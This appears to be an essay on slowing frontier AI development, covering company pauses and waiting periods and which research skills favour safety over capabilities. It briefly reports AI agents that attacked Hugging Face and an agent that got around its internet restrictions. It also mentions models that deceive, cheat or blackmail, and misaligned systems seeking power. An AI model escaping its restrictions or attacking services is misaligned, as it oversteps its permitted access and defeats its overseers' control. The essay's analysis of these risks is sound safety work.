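In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise not to start training a model before it could be sure of having good enough safeguards (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone." The new policy commits the company to being open about risks and matching its rivals' safety efforts. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead.

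This makes the argument depend more on the lead and less on the developer's promise. Recent leads have lasted months at most, so a company that will pause only when it is well ahead may rarely meet that condition when a pause is most needed.

### Slowing down alone

Even a sizeable lead may be too short for the pause that safety work needs. In the earlier example with a fourfold uplift on both sides, safety work was nine months late, so a developer that paused for its entire six-month lead would still have been three months short.

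In June, Anthropic argued against pausing alone, writing that this would change who the front-runner was but wouldn't create the wider deliberation that is missing. It said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did so in a way that everyone could verify. Verification is difficult because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Without it, a company that secretly continued could take the lead.

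In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. The statement says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

The first real pauses followed accidents. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped one type of training for two weeks, Axios reported in August. In September another agent got around its restrictions on internet access, and OpenAI said it would pause training and other tool-using work on its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. By 26 November OpenAI had made two new releases, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. The pauses show that a company can stop for weeks without an agreement. But OpenAI stopped because its agents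 had escaped their limits, so its pauses are weak evidence of whether a leader would give up months to let alignment research catch up.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for a deliberate slowdown. He wrote that calls to pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Today's models, he argued, can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these problems directly. He thought an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, provided companies used it for alignment. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists his other priorities for that time as better operations, research into what happens inside models, and better testing. He preferred checkpoints to an open-ended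 pause, with models having to demonstrate particular safety properties at each one.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump disagreed. Endorsements are easy to make, and the essay's plan relied on industry-wide coordination, which might require governments to relax competition law.

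### Whether rivals would overtake

Rivals who depend on the leader would slow down with it, though the objection to slowing alone assumes they would continue at the same speed. ChinaTalk considers a case in which American companies hold back each new model for an extra six months. Chinese developers would then get new models to learn from roughly six months later, so the gap might not shrink much and could even grow. A limit on American companies' computing power would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it, because each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. If a step takes three times as much, a company that gives up half its chips loses only about two thirds of a step.

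This works best for rivals who follow closely and lack chips, as Chinese companies do. OpenAI and Google have plenty of chips and their own research, so Anthropic can't count on them to slow down when it does. The analysis also suggests that holding back releases preserves a lead without slowing the leader's own capabilities, so it gives alignment research no extra time.

The opposite worry is that a leader makes everyone else go faster, which Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. He calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and rivals adopt them to compete for staff and customers. He writes that the strategy works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". His main evidence that rivals respond comes from recruits who tell the companies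 they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a safety practice. He says those companies soon take more interest in that practice. He is well placed to notice this effect but also has strong reasons to believe in it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's strategy draws others into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race towards better practices. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set a good example from second place. The dispute depends on how much of the leader's influence comes from being first. Anthropic has influenced its rivals, but nobody can say how much less influence it would have had if it had been a few months behind.

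### Anthropic's own slowdown

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had done more on its own than its June position suggested. It had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety and security work wasn't ready. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* quotes him as saying no incident prompted the delay. UA.News notes that smaller-scale research continued, which will make up for part of the lost time.

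Six weeks is about a sixth of the nine-month pause in the earlier example, but the delay is still some evidence that a leading company will use part of its lead for safety. It came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, when it could have alarmed new investors.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei recommended that the law require all developers to wait 60 to 90 days. The waiting period may be the most interesting use of a lead so far because it directly slows capabilities research, which is the half of Bostrom's principle that the coding argument usually leaves out. A developer can apply the delay to its entire research staff, while a customer can only delay its own use of the model.

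Suppose a new model arrives every six weeks, roughly the interval between the unreleased models that METR described. The previous model makes all research twice as fast, and the new one makes it three times as fast. If safety researchers get the new model at once and capabilities researchers wait two weeks, safety work goes 3 times as fast and capabilities work about 2.7 times as fast on average, an advantage of 12%. With a 60-day wait, capabilities researchers would always be at least one model behind, so safety work would go at least 1.5 times as fast as capabilities work, close to the 1.6 that the earlier example requires. Reports of the policy don't mention whether safety teams get new models immediately. The advantage also exists only inside a company that observes the wait. A rival with no such wait could use its newest model for capabilities work the day it finished training.

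## Choosing skills that help safety more than capabilities

A developer can choose which skills to train its models in, whether or not it has a lead. Coding sells well, but it speeds up capabilities research about as directly as any skill could. A developer that wants to favour safety might do better to focus on other skills.

A skill that helps safety more than capabilities must offer benefits beyond those of general capability. If every model gets better at the skill just by getting larger, developers will soon have it anyway and gain little by working on it. Training for the skill also helps capabilities researchers if it makes a model better at everything.

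### Safety scores that follow general capability

Researchers have looked for this problem in safety benchmarks, but not yet in research skills. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), written largely by researchers at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, checked whether the models that do well on safety tests are simply the more capable ones.

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning.
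2. They found the weighted combination of those scores that best separates the models, a technique called principal component analysis. It captured 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed.

Their measure of agreement was Spearman's rank correlation. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, then

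correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The correlation is 100% when the two rankings match, about 0 when they are unrelated and −100% when one reverses the other. If two rankings of four models differ only because the middle two swap places, the correlation is 80%. Pairs of ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%, so a safety benchmark that correlates about that strongly with capability tests probably measures little that they miss.

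| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knows what people consider ethical | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Gives answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Resists jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
| Avoids biased guesses when facts are missing | BBQ (ambiguous questions) | −37% |
| Avoids harming others in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −50% |
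| Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for cyberattacks | WMDP | −86% |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. More capable models knew more about ethics, but they were also more sycophantic. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting general progress as safety progress. They advise researchers to work on problems that making models larger won't solve on its own.

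These correlations compare finished models. They show which properties come with scale, but not whether research on a property also makes models more capable. For example, a method that reduces sycophancy, which scale made worse, could also make the product more useful. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good either, since random scores would have one too.

To test the benchmarks that developers use for agents, five independent researchers ran four of them on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 (Wang, Han and colleagues, *Safety, or Just Capability?*, July 2026). One benchmark, R-Judge, asks a model to label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. On R-Judge's main score, a program that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models with valid results.

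Another benchmark, AgentHarm, counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so it may overstate how safe weak models are. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weaker models in the comparison, got the best AgentHarm score but recognised only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge as harmless.

How researchers score a benchmark can also affect how closely it tracks capability. R-Judge's correlation with a general knowledge test was 71% when Wang and colleagues gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records, but 16% when they counted only the safe ones. Small samples can also mislead. Two benchmarks appeared to trade off against each other across seven models, with a correlation of −64%, but this disappeared when they looked at 18 models.

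The audit by Wang and colleagues suggests that developers can influence safety separately from capability. Models that did better on knowledge tests completed more ordinary tasks but were no better at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. Models with similar knowledge scores also differed in safety depending on who made them. The researchers don't claim that the developers caused those differences, and they ran each model only once per benchmark.

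### Training from human feedback

Training from human feedback shows how hard it is to judge a safety method by its side effects. Paul Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI from 2017, defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought training on people's judgements was the simplest plausible way to align an AI. He expected this to break down when people could no longer judge the results, and he wanted to work on that problem. But few researchers took that problem seriously while the basic method was untested, so he helped build it first. Some later proposals, such as debate between two AIs, use the same components.

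Christiano's critics pointed to ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. One critic, commenting on his essay, thought human feedback was the main difference between ChatGPT and earlier models, and estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano replied that training on written examples would have worked nearly as well. He thought people were reacting mostly to a free chat interface and to progress they had missed.

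Their estimates got closer once they agreed on total AI investment. The critic guessed that the world would invest between $200 billion and $500 billion in AI in 2023, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted that, and estimated that the extra money would bring advanced AI forward by a week or two at most. The critic thought this money sped up advanced AI three to five times as much as the same amount of ordinary AI investment, because more of it went directly towards general AI. Using the highest figures, two weeks multiplied by five, the speedup would be about ten weeks. The critic also saw some chance of a much larger effect through a race between companies.

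Another commenter argued that Christiano's work either made no difference, because other people would have developed the method anyway, or did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters even if it would have happened eventually, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefit. Both points seem right, but timing matters for the harm as well, and nobody has measured how much his work sped up later safety methods.

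The case is a warning for anyone choosing a skill today, because the method was simple and the researchers had clear safety aims, yet years later people still disagreed about whether it had helped on balance. Christiano himself wrote that improving the method is not automatically alignment work, and that researchers should show their project addresses an important failure. A proposal to speed up progress on a skill for the sake of safety should meet at least that standard.

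### Conceptual reasoning

The most obvious candidate is reasoning about philosophical and conceptual questions, which have no known correct answers to check against. It would help with the alignment work that coding agents help with least, such as identifying new dangers or judging whether an argument for a model's safety is sound.

Conceptual reasoning, like other fuzzy work, is hard to train for because people can rate the answers but not check them. Developers could partly get around this by using questions with a checkable part, such as finding the invalid step in an argument. They could also leave the model unchanged and look for better ways to draw out what it can already do. Some safety researchers plan to measure and improve conceptual reasoning in this way because they expect it to help safety work more than capabilities work.

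Capabilities researchers would benefit too, but probably less, because they can usually settle a question by experiment.

Wei Dai has proposed a related skill, strategic competence. AI systems that understood strategy better might conclude that recursive self-improvement is too dangerous and help people arrange a pause. He adds that this could backfire, because a misaligned system would use the same skill to take power.

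### Forecasting

Forecasting skill would help people see dangers coming, and the overall safety assessment of a new model is a forecast. This skill is easier to train than philosophy because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. Developers can also test a model on events that happened after its training data ended, instead of waiting for new ones. But no past events involved a superintelligence, so success at forecasting elections or product launches may not carry over to the forecasts that matter most.

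A company could use the same skill to predict which training runs are worth paying for. The size of this side effect depends partly on what the developer rewards. Forecasters often use the Brier score, in which lower is better. For a model that states how confident it is in each answer, it is the average of

(confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

where accuracy is the share of answers given at that confidence that are right. The first term measures calibration, or whether the model knows how much it knows. The second depends only on how often it is right. A model that is 70% confident and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. One that is 95% confident and right 90% of the time is overconfident, but it scores better, at 0.09.

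Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score correlated 96% with accuracy across chat models, while calibration error alone correlated 20%. Training on the Brier score therefore mostly trains for knowledge. Rewarding only calibration would favour safety more, but a model can be perfectly calibrated and useless. For example, a model that always says "50%" makes no calibration error on a set of questions where half the answers are yes.

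### Checking and criticising research

Safety researchers will soon have far more AI-written work than they can read. A model that found the flaws in that work would help them directly. Developers could train one by planting errors in sound papers for it to find, or by asking it to predict which results other researchers will reproduce. Planted errors might be easier to find than the natural ones that reviewers miss.

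This may be the candidate with the largest benefit to capabilities, because a reliable checker could grade fuzzy work of every kind and let developers train models on tasks they currently can't score. Ren and colleagues argue that much scalable oversight research amounts to capabilities research under another name. They cite two question sets that oversight researchers use, where scores had correlations of 78% and 89% with capability.

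That evidence is weaker than it looks, because it shows that capable models answer those questions well on their own, while an oversight experiment measures how much better a human judge does with a model's help. A method could improve the judge's accuracy without improving the model's answers. But Ren and colleagues also observed that people increasingly used the term for ways of raising mathematics scores, which supports their worry about where the work leads.

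Some researchers fear that developers will rely on AI research that looks convincing but is wrong, which they call "slop". They think preventing this is worth some added progress in general capabilities. If one company is sure to reach superintelligence first, they would even share the methods with it. This reasoning holds only if they are right about both the danger of slop and which company will be first.

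### Looking inside models

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity, for example to find an aim that its behaviour doesn't reveal. An agent could learn this by practising on models in which researchers have planted a hidden habit, so that the researchers know the right answer. Real hidden aims may look different from planted ones, however.

Of the research skills considered here, interpretability probably helps capabilities least. A capabilities researcher can tell from the score whether a change worked, and often doesn't need to know why. Understanding the inside of a model could still help a developer fix a training run or make a model cheaper. The 2024 study by Ren and colleagues doesn't estimate the size of that effect, because it left out interpretability for lack of established benchmarks.

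### Tools beyond alignment research

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025), written for the research institute Forethought, considers more than alignment and recommends speeding up three groups of AI applications.

| Group | Examples | How developers could train them | Possible side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the world | Forecasting, fact-checking, moral philosophy | Collections of known errors and past forecasts | Better judgement in capabilities research |
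| Coordination | Negotiation, checking that countries keep agreements | Benchmarks for the quality of agreements | Easier extortion, or power for a small group |
| Specific dangers | Alignment research, information security, screening for dangerous viruses | Records of expert work, known flaws and threats | Varies, and is largest for alignment and security research |

If AI speeds up safety and capabilities equally, governments have less time to agree on anything. Coding agents do little about this, but coordination tools that helped governments negotiate or verify a pause would give some of that time back. These tools need little skill at AI research, and their side effects are mostly political. For example, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that better ways of making binding commitments would also make threats more credible.

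They expect that extra effort could often bring a tool forward by only weeks or months, since companies will build the profitable ones anyway. During fast progress, though, a few months may determine whether a protective tool arrives before the danger it protects against. They suggested that about 30% of the people working on existential risk should already focus on this. One reader thought 5% was closer, because companies would want good forecasting and negotiation tools for their own reasons. They replied that the leading AI company will also have an obvious interest in automating safety research, so the reader's argument would count against that work too.

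### Shared bottlenecks

The main objection to all these proposals is that the same weaknesses hold back both safety and capabilities research. Current models reason badly about messy questions and are unreliable where nobody can check their work. Fixing either weakness would also help people build the next model. Critics add that the gains from narrow training tend to spread to other skills. For example, training models on logic puzzles has improved their scores on unrelated mathematics tests.

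The extent of the overlap matters, as the earlier example shows. In that example, safety work is mostly judgement, and coding agents made 70% of capabilities research and 40% of safety work ten times as fast. Suppose a better reasoner now makes the remaining work twice as fast.

| Where the new skill helps | Dangerous system arrives | Safety work finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1.9 years | 5.1 years |
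| Capabilities and safety research equally | 1.1 years | 2.7 years |
| Safety research only | 1.9 years | 2.7 years |

Even if the skills needed for safety and capabilities research overlap completely, improving them cuts the delay in safety work from more than three years to about a year and a half, because safety research involves more of the judgement that they speed up. But it also brings the dangerous system nine months closer. With no overlap, the delay is about ten months. Real skills fall between these cases. Part of the remaining capabilities work is waiting for chips, which better reasoning can't shorten, so the overlap may be smaller than the critics fear.

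The critics also object that people need to trust an AI, as well as find it skilful, before handing alignment research over to it. Larger models may well learn to reason better without special effort, but nobody knows how to make them reliably honest. The critics would therefore work on alignment directly, for example by making models less likely to notice when someone is testing them. Direct alignment work seems a better use of most safety researchers' time. The same objection applies to coding agents, which are no easier to trust and help capabilities more.

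Supporters of these proposals sometimes claim both that AI companies neglect a skill that would be easy to improve and that outsiders could hardly speed up such a well-funded industry. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if the companies have missed something easy and useful, an outsider who finds it will help them.

### What practice in coding teaches

A company might answer that choosing a skill is unnecessary, because an AI that can do AI research will soon produce models that are good at everything else, including philosophy. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that it won't. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Reed warns readers that he makes bombastic claims, often flippantly, but the argument is a serious one:

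1. Models get good at what they can practise.
2. Coding is unusually easy to practise because programmers leave the work itself behind as text. For most jobs, the internet has only descriptions and advice, which is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games.
3. Learning more from each example doesn't help when there are no examples.
4. Simulated practice needs a reliable judge. Human maintainers would reject almost half of the code changes that AI graders accept on one popular benchmark. Other information, such as what customers will want, doesn't exist until somebody offers them the product.

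Reed concludes that most skills will come from slow, expensive use in the real world. A company that automated AI research in isolation would raise its own test scores without gaining the abilities the tests are meant to measure.

This is a problem for fuzzy work. Models can imitate the many arguments philosophers have written down, but they get no signal about which ones are right. Reed's remedy, real-world use, doesn't help establish whether a very capable AI is safe, because the failure that showed it wasn't could be a catastrophe. Capabilities research is much less affected. Reed accepts that coding is an exception, because a company like Anthropic uses its own coding tools and its staff see every day whether they work. His argument implies that a coding lead would speed up capabilities research first and do little for the judgement that safety work lacks.

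The same argument could give safety work more time, since dangerous general systems would also need real-world practice. If that practice added two years that AI can't shorten, a fourfold uplift on both sides would bring the dangerous system after 3.25 years instead of 1.25. The eight years of safety work would take two, finishing more than a year before the system arrived. But a system can be dangerous without being good at everything. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face used a skill that models had practised a great deal.

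Reed offers analogies and examples, not an experiment on how far training in one skill improves others, and he allows that training may carry over better than he thinks. This uncertainty matters for the whole choice of skills. If training carries over easily, a coding lead will also bring the fuzzy benefits its defenders claim, such as better reasoning, but training a skill chosen for safety will also improve capabilities. If it carries over poorly, a coding lead won't produce good alignment researchers, but a developer can train a safety skill without helping capabilities much.

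### A general skill or a safety tool

Besides improving a model's general skill, safety researchers can build tools on top of existing models by collecting specialised data, writing instructions and software around the model, or making it easier to use. Anthropic's August study did this with Opus 4.8.

Most of the software in that study, such as the shared forum and the monitors, would work as well for capabilities research. If someone replaced the deception benchmarks with mathematics benchmarks, the same agents would try to raise mathematics scores. The safety-specific parts were the benchmarks for each failure, the hidden tests and the audits. The agents needed these parts, so money spent on measuring bad behaviour helps safety and gives capabilities researchers little.

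A small team can build a tool without leading in AI or training a large model. It can also give the tool to safety researchers first, as Anthropic and OpenAI give hacking tools to defenders first. But the benefit may not last. If a tool makes a safety team 30% faster for six months before a new model can do the same without it, the team gains less than two months of work. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think short-lived tools can still be worth building if the gain falls in a critical period. Such tools can also produce data for building the next tool.

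Tools can also end up advancing capabilities. Asking a model to think step by step began as a simple way to get better answers, and it helped inspire the reasoning models that companies sell today. A tool that draws out better conceptual reasoning might spread the same way, while tests for hidden aims have fewer other uses.

Safety-minded developers and researchers may have their clearest advantage in training data. If Reed's argument is right, models need records of work being done, and published alignment papers leave out the failed attempts and the reasons for abandoning them. Safety researchers have those in their notes, drafts and meeting records. A developer could train a model on its own safety team's records and keep the model inside the company, without having the best coding system or selling one.
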